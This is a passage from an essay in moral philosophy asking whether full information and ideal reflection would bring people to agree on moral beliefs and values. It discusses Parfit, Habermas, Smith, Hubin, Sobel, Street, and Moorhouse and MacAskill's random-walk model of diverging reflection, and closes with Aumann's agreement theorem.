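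This explains many disagreements well, but not all of them. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the death penalty would be wrong even if it deterred murder may have nothing to gain from either answer. Enoch himself doubts that factual error explains the rest. He thinks a Nazi would be very unlikely to start supporting human rights after learning that Jews feel pain and humiliation as other people do. Brink's explanation may also count against convergence, because people who start from different convictions could each reach a coherent system through careful reflection without reaching the same one.

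Parfit's hope of convergence is hard to assess. Sampson remarks in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that philosophers seem no closer to agreeing about ethics than they were in Socrates' day. Parfit could reply that for most of that time few of them were free to reason without religious assumptions. But professional philosophers have plenty of time, know one another's arguments and are trained to spot errors, so we might expect them to have moved at least somewhat towards agreement. Their continuing disagreement counts somewhat against convergence, though less than it would if their conditions were close to ideal.

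### Parfit's convergence claim

Parfit made his hope more precise in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that we and others would have similar normative beliefs (beliefs about what people ought to do or have reason to do) if everyone met these conditions:

- they knew all the relevant non-normative facts;
- they used the same normative concepts;
- they understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
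- they were not under any distorting influence.

Michael Smith had made a parallel claim about what fully rational people would *desire*. Parfit's claim is about beliefs, and he needed it because he thought we recognise moral truths by thinking, much as we recognise that a proof is valid, since we can't see or measure them. If many other people would still reject our moral beliefs under ideal conditions, we would have to suppose that we have this ability and they don't, which Parfit thought we could not rationally believe.

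Parfit did not expect agreement on everything. He expected "similar" beliefs, which can differ in detail, and he thought that many moral comparisons are imprecise, so that some questions have no exact answer. He also tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Discussion can build on some existing agreement. Sampson notes that philosophers hardly ever dispute that pain is bad, or that a person's skin colour alone is no reason to harm them. But two people can agree that pain is bad and still disagree about whether one person may suffer so that five others can avoid suffering, and most moral disputes are about choices of this kind.

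It is hard to say what counts as a distorting influence. Lack of sleep, hope of gain and fear of disgrace clearly count, because we know they lead people to wrong answers on subjects where we can check. Stevenson's cold man, who knows everything about the effects of poor relief and still doesn't care, may have none of these defects. Parfit could say that the man would come to see the suffering of the poor as a reason to help them, which would be a prediction about psychology. Or he could count coldness as a distorting influence because it makes people overlook reasons, but that would assume the sympathetic man is right, and a defender of the cold man could equally call sympathy the distortion.

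Parfit faced this difficulty with Nietzsche, who sometimes wrote that suffering was good. In a chapter on Nietzsche, Parfit argued that he often did not have the same normative concepts in mind, and that some of his claims came from distorting influences, such as the need to make his own suffering bearable. This may be an accurate account of Nietzsche. But if every serious opponent is found to have failed one of the conditions, we should ask whether we would have examined an ally as closely.

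Davis finds a similar difficulty in attempts to define a competent moral judge. Two judges can be informed, disinterested and psychologically healthy and still disagree, and we can guarantee agreement only by requiring them to hold particular moral beliefs.

Parfit's conditions can be morally neutral if we count an influence as distorting only when we can identify it without first deciding who is right. His claim that people would agree under these conditions is then a prediction that could be false. It no longer follows from the nature of truth, and nobody has been able to test it.

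### Habermas and the rules of discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas began from what people do when they argue, rather than from an ability to recognise moral truths. He was a cognitivist in a broad sense, because he held that moral norms can be right or wrong in a way analogous to truth, though he did not think they describe facts. In *Discourse Ethics* (1983) he set out the rules of an ideal discussion, which he adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may introduce or question any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

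Habermas combined these rules with a test for norms, which he called the principle of universalisation. A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept how its general observance would probably affect each person's interests. Suppose farmers along a river consider letting those upstream take as much water as they like. This rule fails if the farmers downstream could not accept being left with dry fields. A rule that shares out water by farm size might pass. Hare's universalisability asks each person to imagine being in the others' position. Habermas thought this was not enough because people can misjudge what others need, so those affected should actually discuss the norm together.

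He derived the principle roughly as follows:

1. People who seriously argue that a norm is right are trying to convince others with reasons.
2. In doing so they already take the rules of discussion for granted. It would be self-defeating to say, "We convinced ourselves that this norm is justified by keeping out everyone who might object."
3. People who argue about a norm also know what it means to justify one, which is to show that it regulates a shared matter in the common interest of those affected.
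4. So anyone who argues about whether a norm is right has implicitly accepted that it must be one that all those affected could accept.

Critics, among them the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, objected that the rules of discussion only govern how people treat one another's arguments. An upstream landowner could let the farmers downstream speak, answer every point they make, and still conclude that his rule is right although they can't accept it. He would not be contradicting himself, because he never agreed to give them a veto.

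Habermas agreed that a rule binding people in a discussion need not bind them outside it. He replied that he was deriving only a principle for testing norms, and that the norms themselves would have to come from actual discussions. On his account, the landowner isn't free to reject the test. If the landowner says that the rule is *right* for the farmers downstream, and not just that he can enforce it, he must think there are reasons that they too could accept.

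This reply depends heavily on the third step. Someone who thinks that God's commands, or the achievements of a gifted few, justify norms has a view of justification that does not require the consent of everyone affected. Habermas would have to say that such people misunderstand justification, but they might reply that they simply disagree with him about it. In later work he presented the principle more cautiously, as a proposal for people who no longer share a religion or way of life but still want to settle their conflicts by giving reasons.

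Habermas also expected agreement on fewer questions than Parfit did. He distinguished moral questions, about what is equally good for everyone, from what he called ethical questions, about what sort of life is good for me or for us. People answer ethical questions in light of their own history and identity, so he saw no reason for everyone to reach the same answer. He required universal agreement only on norms of justice. He suggested that abortion might turn out to be an ethical question, because people's views on it may be inseparable from how they understand themselves. The moral question would then be how people who disagree about abortion can live together on fair terms.

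If Nadia objects to selling kidneys because of what she thinks the human body is, Habermas would not expect discussion to change her mind. He might still expect her and Tom to reach a consensus on a law, meaning an agreement based on reasons that convince everyone in the same way. He distinguished this from a compromise, which each side can accept for its own reasons.

Habermas's account closes the gap in the argument from truth. If a valid norm is one that everyone could accept in an ideal discussion, its validity can't be hidden from the people in that discussion. But the definition doesn't ensure that every conflict has such a norm. If a fanatic and his victims could not accept any common rule, then no rule for their conflict would be valid under Habermas's principle.

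### Truth without convergence

Davis agrees that moral judgements can be true or false and that their truth isn't relative to a culture or a set of standards, but he denies that people would always agree under ideal conditions. He calls this view *divergentism*. A relativist can say that Nadia and Tom are both right by their own standards, but Davis holds that at least one of them is wrong.

Davis defends it for cognitivists who are not realists and who think that moral truth depends in some way on human responses or practices. On such views there are no independent moral facts to detect, so the truth of a moral claim depends partly on the standards that govern moral argument. These standards include being consistent and discounting the opinions of people who are uninformed or have an interest in the outcome. But applying them takes judgement, and Davis argues that two people could follow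 all the standards and still judge differently.

Davis illustrates this with an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson about abortion. She compared a woman who becomes pregnant despite using contraception to a homeowner who locks the window but finds that a burglar has broken in. The homeowner need not let the burglar stay. Two people might consider every fact and objection and still disagree about whether this comparison is convincing. Each would think the other had misjudged it, but neither could point to an error that the other would recognise. Davis calls such an error a *bare mistake*, meaning one that we can describe only by arguing about the disputed question itself. By contrast, we can identify an arithmetical slip or poor eyesight without settling who is right.

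One objection appeals to *conciliationism*, the view that if someone equally intelligent and well informed disagrees with me, I should suspend judgement, or at least become less sure, because I may be the one who has gone wrong. If two people who disagreed under ideal conditions both suspended judgement, they would no longer disagree. Davis replies that disagreement is worrying in ordinary life because it may show that I have missed something. His definition of ideal conditions includes certainty that nobody has missed anything, so disagreement would not be evidence that I had. I could still be mistaken without having missed anything, but asking whether I am is just asking again whether my belief is correct, and I still have my reasons for thinking that it is.

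This reply is ingenious, but it makes it hard to see what Davis means by "true". If no independent fact favours either person, and both have followed the standards of moral argument, what makes one of them wrong? Davis answers that no one can say from a neutral position, and that each person can only give reasons for their own view. This is close to Stevenson's mature position, on which calling a moral judgement true amounts to repeating it. Davis notes that Wright once held a version of divergentism but gave it up because of the argument about rhubarb.

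Enoch defends a much stronger realism, on which moral truths don't depend on human responses. He thinks some disagreements would remain after careful reflection, but he denies that this is a serious problem for realists. In his main example, Joan and John, both careful and sober, do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe that the calculation has only one correct answer. A moral realist can say the same about Dan and Dana, who disagree about whether the state should ban certain drugs. We could insist that neither of them has any cognitive shortcoming only if we assumed that there is no moral fact for one of them to have missed, and therefore that realism is false.

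The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks in one respect. When people like Joan and John check each other's work, they nearly always find the error and agree, but Dan and Dana could check each other's reasoning for years without finding one. Enoch says his point would hold even if Joan and John never agreed, which is fair as a defence of realism. But his reply can't support a prediction of convergence, because it gives us a reason to think that Dan or Dana has a shortcoming only if we are already realists. Someone who isn't a realist can agree with Enoch about what realists are entitled to believe and still hold that disagreement can be permanent.

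Enoch also argues that the case against realism may defeat itself. Philosophers disagree about realism as persistently as people disagree about abortion. If persistent disagreement showed that there was no truth about a subject, there would be no truth about whether realism is false. Sampson extends this worry to arguments that try to undermine moral beliefs without denying moral truth. For example, conciliationists say that we should suspend judgement about much of ethics because excellent philosophers disagree about it, but excellent philosophers also disagree about conciliationism. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from disagreement to scepticism, but it doesn't show that Nadia and Tom would ever agree.

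### Is truth idle if people can't agree on it?

Someone might reply that moral truths are no use if even ideal inquirers couldn't reach them. Wright imagined that each culture has its own moral standards and that no amount of reflection would bring them together. He saw little consolation in there still being real moral facts if some cultures, perhaps including ours, would never discover them. Enoch concedes that a completely inaccessible realm of moral facts would be "a very small comfort", because realists could keep their realism only by giving up moral knowledge.

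The charge is fair if nobody can reach the truth, but permanent disagreement doesn't imply that. If Dana is right about drugs and Dan is wrong, Dana may know a truth that Dan would never accept. Davis similarly says that a truth isn't unknowable just because some people fail to know it. This leaves the difficulty that troubled Parfit. Dana has to explain why she can recognise the truth when an equally careful and informed person can't, and Dan can offer the same explanation in his own favour. The fact that one of them is right doesn't help a third person decide which of them to follow.

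### Would agreement be a sign of truth?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that even if people came to agree about ethics, this would not show that they had discovered the truth. In science, he thought, we can hope for agreement that is best explained by the answer representing how things are. Physicists with different interests and backgrounds come to agree about the electron partly because electrons affect their instruments in the same way. Williams saw no such hope for ethics, at least for very general judgements about what is right or good. He allowed that people might converge on ethical views, but he did not think moral facts would explain it.

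Moral agreement can be explained in many other ways. Enoch mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Sharon Street that natural selection accounts for much of it. People who cared nothing for their children or their own survival would have left few descendants, so we would expect most people to value both, whether or not they are valuable. Coercion can also produce agreement, as it did when the Mormons gave up polygamy. Williams thought the best explanation of uncoerced ethical agreement would be what human beings need in order to live well together.

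Wright offers a test of whether moral facts explain anything. If a pond is frozen, the ice explains why people believe it is frozen, and also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why someone slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. The wrongness of breaking a promise may help explain why people believe it is wrong, but it is much harder to think of anything the wrongness explains without first affecting what someone thinks or feels about it.

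Some realists believe they can meet this challenge. Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 1984 that opposition to slavery grew when it did partly because slavery in the Americas was morally worse than earlier forms. If he is right, a moral fact helped cause one of the clearest cases of moral convergence in history. But a historian could seemingly explain the opposition by describing the floggings, the sale of children away from their parents and the near impossibility of gaining freedom, without adding that any of it was wrong. A non-cognitivist can accept that explanation, and could likewise accept Parfit's prediction as a forecast that people who know enough about suffering will come to oppose it.

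## Would full information and reflection lead people to the same values?

Parfit predicted that people would come to agree in their *beliefs* about what they have reason to do. But someone can believe that he ought to give money to famine relief without wanting to, so people who shared all their moral beliefs might still disagree in attitude. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that full information and careful reflection would also lead people to *want* the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith restates that argument, explains why he now thinks it fails, and offers a replacement.

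Smith was trying to reconcile three plausible claims. The first is that moral judgements are objective, so two people who contradict each other can't both be right. The second is that they are practical, meaning that someone who judges an act right normally has some motivation to do it. The third, from David Hume, is that people act because they desire something and believe the act will bring it about, so a belief alone doesn't motivate anyone. These claims seem to conflict, because it is hard to see how moral judgements could motivate people if they are beliefs, or be objective if they are desires. Smith's solution was that a moral judgement is a belief about what we would desire if we were fully rational.

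His argument for convergence went roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it.
2. Reasons are the same for everyone. If one person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances, so does anybody else in those circumstances.
3. So there are reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.
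4. Moral argument tends to bring people to agree, so we can be fairly confident that fully rational people would.
5. So we can be fairly confident that there are reasons, including moral ones.

A "reason" here is something that justifies an act, which may differ from what motivates it. A hungry woman who eats a mushroom because she thinks it is edible has a motive for eating it. But if the mushroom is poisonous, she has no good reason to eat it, because a version of her who knew the facts would not want her to.

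Smith took his standard of full rationality from Bernard Williams. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. They serve as advisers rather than models to copy. Suppose a man would do better to eat an apple than a chocolate, but can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself. His fully rational self would eat the apple without needing the pinch. But if the pinch would hurt enough, that self might advise him to eat the chocolate.

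Step 3 requires agreement among all *possible* rational beings, whatever they wanted to begin with, which is much stronger than a prediction about human beings. Smith thought that basing morality on agreement among actual people would make it depend on an accident. If every actual person wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, they would all agree, but in another possible world everyone might have wanted something else, and the moral facts there would be different. Smith held instead that "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires".

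### How could coherence change what people want?

Stevenson thought that a fact changes an attitude only if the attitude depends on a belief. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, thinks facts can also give someone a motive to change an attitude that doesn't depend on a belief. For example, someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may try to lose his taste for them after learning that they terrify his family. But he does this because he also cares about his family, and a person without that concern would have no motive to change. So facts alone can't lead people to the same values if their deepest desires differ.

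Convergence would therefore have to come mostly from correct deliberation, which includes working out the means to one's ends and imagining vividly what the alternatives would be like. Smith thought the most important part was trying to justify one's desires by fitting them into a coherent and unified whole. Suppose two people want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, and find none they are willing to defend. Each then comes to want strangers to flourish too, for its own sake, without having learned any new fact about them.

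Smith explained the change through beliefs about what is desirable. Someone who believes it would be good for strangers to flourish but doesn't want them to is incoherent. She can fix this by changing either the belief or the desire. If the arguments for the belief are good, she will keep it, and her desire will change to match. On this account, people reason about what is worth wanting much as they reason about anything else.

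It isn't obvious that desires have to be unified in this way. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could tidy this up by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he would be correcting. Parfit made a similar criticism, and Smith replies that Parfit showed at most that some desires don't have to be unified. That seems right about the fruit. People don't usually think they need to justify liking oranges, but many think they should be able to justify ignoring a stranger in need. However, someone may think that "She is my friend and he isn't" is already a justification, and the idea of coherence doesn't show that he is wrong.

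Smith also can't define correct deliberation as whatever leads to the right desires, because his theory defines the right desires as those that correct deliberation produces. Hubin compares this to John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice. The winner of a fair lottery deserves the prize only because the draw was fair, and there is no separate test of who should have won. Likewise, any convergence in people's desires has to come from the process of deliberation itself.

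### Do reasons have to be the same for everyone?

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects step 2. Smith had argued that if reasons varied from person to person, people who disagreed about them would be talking past each other. I would mean "a reason for me", you would mean "a reason for you", and we could both be right. Sobel replies that we can still argue about the same person's reasons. If you and I disagree about whether Anna has a reason to move to Leeds, we disagree about what she would want after deliberating properly. That question has one answer, just as the question of how red wine affects her body does.

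Smith's other argument was that if my rational desires depend on the desires I happened to start with, they are arbitrary, and arbitrary desires can't justify anything. Sobel thinks this assumes what Smith has to prove. His own preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is arbitrary, since he could be perfectly rational without it, but it still seems to give him a reason to order chocolate. Taken literally, Smith's view also implies that if fully rational beings would not all agree, nobody has a reason to do anything, even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

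Sobel is persuasive about reasons in general, but less so against the idea that *moral* reasons must be the same for everyone. He admits that someone who bases reasons on each person's desires probably can't show that any moral reasons apply to all rational agents as such. A defender of Smith could therefore accept that rational people may differ about matters of taste, such as ice cream, and still hold that they would converge about cruelty.

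In 1994 Smith tried to reconcile convergence in values with differences in taste. He preferred beer to wine, and he accepted that someone who preferred wine had a reason to go to a different bar. But he counted their preferences as part of their circumstances, so he could agree that *if he preferred wine*, he too would have a reason to go to the wine bar. On this view, two people with opposite tastes can both want anyone in a given situation to drink what he or she likes.

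Sobel calls this a clever way to deal with tastes, but argues that it fails for ideals. He borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. In contrast, Gibbard wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty. Suppose one person treats dressing well as an ideal, and wants to keep doing it even if she stops caring about clothes. Another person thinks that anyone who stops caring should wear whatever is comfortable. They want different things for someone with exactly the same circumstances and preferences.

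Smith's rational agents would agree fully only if they agreed on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and shared all their ideals. Many of these ideals aren't moral. A woman can have an ideal of caring about clothes without thinking that other people are irrational or wrong to care less. Full agreement would therefore require reflection either to give everyone her ideal or to make her lose it, and Smith gives no reason to expect either.

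One could defend the claim by describing people's aims more vaguely. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life. But, as Sobel points out, they could agree on that and still disagree in almost any way about how to live.

### Could reflection drive people apart?

Hubin accepts for the sake of argument that reasons must be the same for everyone, and asks whether Smith's kind of deliberation would produce agreement. He imagines one person who wants others to flourish for its own sake, and another who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Even if both had all their factual errors corrected and deliberated for as long as they liked about how to make their desires coherent, each could build a unified set of aims around his original desire. Hubin therefore sees no reason to think they would ever agree.

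Perhaps nobody like the second person exists, or perhaps such people always have some other desire through which an argument could change their values. Real people might then converge, but Hubin says the cause would be a lucky fact about human nature, not rationality itself. This distinction matters a great deal to Smith, who needs agreement among all possible rational beings, but less to someone who only wants to know whether humans would agree.

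In Hubin's next example, two people start out much closer together, and reflection widens their disagreement. I want a slightly steeper income tax than you do. As we both learn the facts and look for principles that fit our views, I come to want a radically egalitarian society and you come to want one with hardly any redistribution. Hubin points out that Smith's hope fails if even one conceivable pair of rational agents could permanently disagree like this, and that nothing in Smith's account of deliberation rules it out. He doesn't claim that it usually happens.

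Hubin also argues that reflection might not lead even one person to a single result. He thinks it almost certain that at least one set of desires could develop into two or more different sets, each reached by removing false beliefs, adding true ones and deliberating correctly. He compares this to science, where many different theories can fit any finite set of observations. Suppose a doctor wants to tell her patients the truth and also wants to spare them pain. She might unify these desires under the principle of respecting people's choices, or under the principle of making their lives go well. The two principles have different implications for whether she should tell a patient that he is dying if he would be happier not knowing.

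If Hubin is right, the doctor has no single fully rational self to consult, so step 1 of Smith's argument is in doubt even before we compare her with other people. Smith could reply that the doctor has a reason to do something only if *all* her possible rational selves would want her to do it. That would give a definite answer in some cases, but it would leave her with no reason either way in the cases where she most wants advice.

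Sobel and Hubin show that coherence and information don't guarantee agreement, though neither proves that people would disagree under ideal conditions. Anyone who expects agreement therefore needs evidence about what people are like. Smith's evidence was the history of moral argument, but that history can be explained in other ways.

### Smith's second attempt

Smith now accepts that the 1994 argument fails, for a reason he takes from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. People who try to make their moral views coherent have to start from the views they already have, and if those are bad, the result may be bad too. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). Each considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that acts are wrong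 if they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

If reasons are the same for everyone and two ideal reasoners still end up with different desires, at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But Smith can't identify the good premises as the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there is such a truth. In 1994 he said that people who fail to converge are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what either of these was without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

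In his new argument, Smith starts from what an agent is and tries to make no moral assumptions. He takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite, for example, lives off a host, so a good parasite does this successfully. An agent has desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts on both. Smith argues that the best agent *robustly* does what he has most reason to do, meaning that he would still do it if his circumstances had been different, so his success isn't a fluke.

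Suppose that, as Hume's followers think, an agent's reasons depend only on what he would want if his desires were coherent and he knew how to satisfy them. Smith adds self-control, since an agent who can resist temptation will act on his reasons more reliably. But this agent is still threatened by himself at other times and by other people. If he wants fame at twenty and peace at fifty, he may spend his twenties wrecking what he will later need. Other people's desires may also lead them to get in his way. He will be safe from them only if their desires happen to fit with his, he can dominate them, or they can't reach him, and even then he could easily have been less lucky.

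Smith proposes that an ideal agent has two further desires. The first is for everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires. Smith calls this a desire to help. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, except where they would use it to interfere with others. The agent lives among other ideal agents who have the same desires. If one of them loses the desire not to interfere, he still has a *reason* not to, and he can use his self-control to act on it. Smith concludes that such agents are more robustly disposed than Hume's to do what they have most reason to do, and that agents can be criticized for lacking the two desires.

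The argument moves from what makes a good agent to what people should want without justifying that step. A tapeworm that feeds poorly is a bad parasite, but we wouldn't say it has any reason to feed better. Likewise, someone who cares nothing for others could accept that he is a bad agent and ask why that should bother him. Enoch makes a well-known objection of this kind to theories that derive norms from agency. A person could say he is content to be a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except try to meet the standard for agents.

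The argument also has difficulty getting from one person's success to concern for others. My desire not to interfere with you does nothing for my safety, which depends on *your* desire not to interfere with me. Smith answers by applying one standard to all agents. If each of them needs the others to have this desire, then having it is part of what makes any of them ideal. But a powerful agent may think he is already secure enough, and he has no obvious reason to accept a standard designed to make everyone secure. Smith postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

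Even if Smith's new argument succeeds, it would establish much less convergence than his old one, and he himself calls the resulting convergence "more limited". All ideal agents share the desire to help and the desire not to interfere, but everything else they want is up to them. Smith says he was wrong in 1994 to require agreement about how to live. He now thinks the arbitrariness of our other desires makes it possible to choose a life of one's own.

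The two shared desires would not settle many moral disputes either. Smith admits that the argument leaves their content and relative weight extremely vague. Tom can say that a ban on selling kidneys interferes with people who want to sell. Nadia can say that a market endangers the health, and therefore the abilities, of people who are already poor. Both appeal to the desires that Smith attributes to every ideal agent. Smith suggests that people could make the shared reasons more precise by arguing further or agreeing on social rules. But further argument might divide them, as it divided Shinger and Shcanlon, and people can agree on a rule without coming to share the values behind it.

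### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard's coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, is a better-known version of Hubin's person who wants others to suffer. He wants this above all else. He knows every fact, can imagine exactly what his victims feel, and has no desire that conflicts with his aim. He isn't angry, deluded or confused, and telling him more about pain would only make him better at causing it.

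Street uses such characters to defend the view that a person's reasons follow from their own values and the facts. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that anyone who acts for reasons at all is committed to some moral principles. Street denies this. She thinks that merely valuing things and reasoning about them commits people to very little, and that what they ought to do depends on the values they happen to start from. On her view, if a coherent Caligula existed, he would have reason to torture people.

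Many philosophers think this conclusion is absurd enough to refute the view. But Street need not say that Caligula's victims should put up with him, since the rest of us have other values that give us excellent reasons to stop him. She can't say, however, that he is making a mistake by his own standards. Smith can now say that Caligula is a defective agent because he lacks the desire not to interfere, but Caligula might agree with that description and still not change his behavior.

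Being able to imagine a coherent Caligula doesn't show that such a person has ever lived. The historical Caligula presumably had many desires that could have conflicted with his cruelty.

### Are some aims irrational in themselves?

Parfit thought some aims are irrational even if they are coherent and fully informed. His example in *Reasons and Persons* is a man with *future-Tuesday indifference*. He cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows the agony will be just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

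If Parfit is right, rational people must have more than coherent desires, and reason can condemn an aim directly. In *On What Matters*, he argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, even if they would not want this after ideal deliberation. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports that Parfit thought one of the main weaknesses of theories that base reasons on desires was their failure to account for our intuitions about future reasons.

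Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* by imagining the man in more detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her point that if his preferences change at midnight, he will spend Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged on Monday. His earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self, because they are plotting to make it suffer. Our sense that something has gone wrong may come from this conflict and not from the aim itself. If instead he still doesn't mind when Tuesday arrives, it is doubtful that he is in agony, since minding it seems to be part of what agony is.

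Street's reply makes the example less decisive but doesn't remove the intuition behind it. On Monday the man knows he will be screaming on Tuesday, and it still seems that he ought to care. People who share this intuition have some reason to think that at least one aim is irrational in itself.

The man with future-Tuesday indifference draws a line between days that even he can't explain. Caligula's desire for other people to suffer doesn't depend on an arbitrary line through his own future, and someone could think him monstrous without thinking him irrational. Parfit believed that the suffering of others also gives everyone reasons, but Caligula denies this, and the Tuesday case doesn't show that he is wrong.

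Parfit's reply, which uses "rational" in the thick sense, can rule out a few bizarre aims that almost nobody has. It helps much less when a devout monk and an ambitious scientist disagree about what makes a life worth living, because neither person's aim looks irrational in itself.

### Agreement that doesn't move anyone

In their Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people with power would both arrive at the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, whether or not moral realism is true.

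If moral realism is true, they think people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anybody wants might be very strange, and might demand things that people don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it doesn't, people could all believe the moral truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If it does, people may prefer not to learn the truth, so that they won't feel motivated to act on it.

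Whether people follow the truth therefore depends partly on what they care about at the start. Someone may want to help the poor and also believe that this is the best thing to do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it, or she might go on helping the poor because that was what she cared about all along. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are more like the person who goes on as before. In their example, you may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

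This is a problem for Smith's theory as well. Even if all our fully rational selves wanted the same things, we might find what they wanted alien. Smith could answer that someone who believes her rational self would want her to do something, but doesn't want to do it, is incoherent. But she can remove the incoherence by deciding that this remote, altered person isn't an authority on what she should do.

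### Free parameters

If realism is false, the gap between moral truth and motivation is much smaller, because what is good for people to do depends in some way on what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect agreement in that case. Suppose that what is good, from my point of view, is what I would want after ideal reflection. Everyone might still reach the same result if there were one correct way to reflect. But people who doubt that there are objective facts about value will usually also doubt that there are any about how to reflect on it. If I don't accept the supposedly correct process, it is hard to see why I should follow it instead of the one I prefer.

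Each person then has to settle questions of method that facts and logic do not answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these *free parameters*. These choices include which of two conflicting convictions to give up, how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from one's present views in response. Two people who start with identical values could answer these questions differently and end up with very different values. The choice of method is therefore a further source of the underdetermination Hubin describes.

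People who accept the same moral theory can still disagree about what is valuable. Suppose two people have both become classical utilitarians, and want the world to contain as much happiness as possible. They still have to decide what happiness is and which experiences have the most of it. Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. With advanced technology, people could create experiences that nobody has ever had, and the two utilitarians might rank them quite differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that hoping shared human preferences would lead them to the same answer is like hoping two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

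Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as hard exercise or a sad film. So people could agree on exactly how attractive each experience is and still disagree about how good it is. This is their answer to the possible objection that experiences have a built-in ranking because creatures are drawn to some and repelled by others.

A more promising reply is that people might come to want others to get what they want, and to want this for its own sake. This resembles Smith's desire to help, and it would make people's aims overlap without making them identical. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is a reason to expect some convergence, but they think our reflective selves may differ so much from us, and from one another, that we can't count on it. They compare counting on it to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be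 best friends for ever.

### Reflection as a walk

People today seem to agree about a good deal, including the value of health and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be because they have done so little reflecting. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together. But if their directions differ by five degrees, the gap between them grows from less than a metre after ten metres to nearly nine miles after a hundred miles.

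In a note, Forethought's essay models each person's reflection as a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, on a flat plane. Everyone starts at the same point and moves independently. At any moment, the expected distance between two people is √2 times the expected distance of either from the start. The expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so if they reflect for a hundred times as long, they end up ten times as far apart on average. This distance therefore grows more slowly than it does with the straight paths, but it never stops growing.

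The walks in this model are independent, but real people read the same books and hear one another's arguments, so a consideration that moves one person will often move another the same way. If the correlation between their steps is ρ, the factor √2 becomes √(2(1 − ρ)). With a correlation of 0.9, the gap between two people is a little under half the distance each has travelled. Discussion would make them diverge much more slowly, but the gap would still grow without limit unless their steps matched perfectly.

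The more important assumption is that nothing pulls the walkers towards any particular place. If something did, and the pull got stronger the further they strayed, the gap between them would level off, and it would shrink to nothing if the random steps also died away. A realist who thinks that people can recognise moral truth believes in such a pull. A non-realist can too, if human nature keeps drawing people back to similar concerns. The walk leaves out any such pull, so it can't show that reflection drives people apart. It does show that present agreement is poor evidence of future agreement unless we have some reason to think a pull exists.

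Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very high standard for agreement. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small differences in people's final values could lead them to want quite different futures. On that assumption, two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best have not converged. For most purposes, though, we would say they agree about nearly everything, and they would probably vote the same way on whether to let Nadia's neighbours sell their kidneys.

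## Do the theorems about rational agreement apply to values?

Smith hoped to prove that rational people must come to want the same things. Economists have proved something similar about what people believe. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) showed that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal.

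An *event* here is anything that is either true or false in each possible state of the world, such as rain in Leeds tomorrow. A person's *prior* is the probability she gives the event before she gets any information. Her *posterior* is her current probability, which she reaches by updating her prior on her information according to the rules of probability. Economists call people who update this way Bayesians. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling them to each other.

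According to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, two people share a prior if they would believe the same thing given the same information (quoted in Econlib, 2015). So Aumann's theorem covers people who have different information, but not people who would draw different conclusions from the same information.

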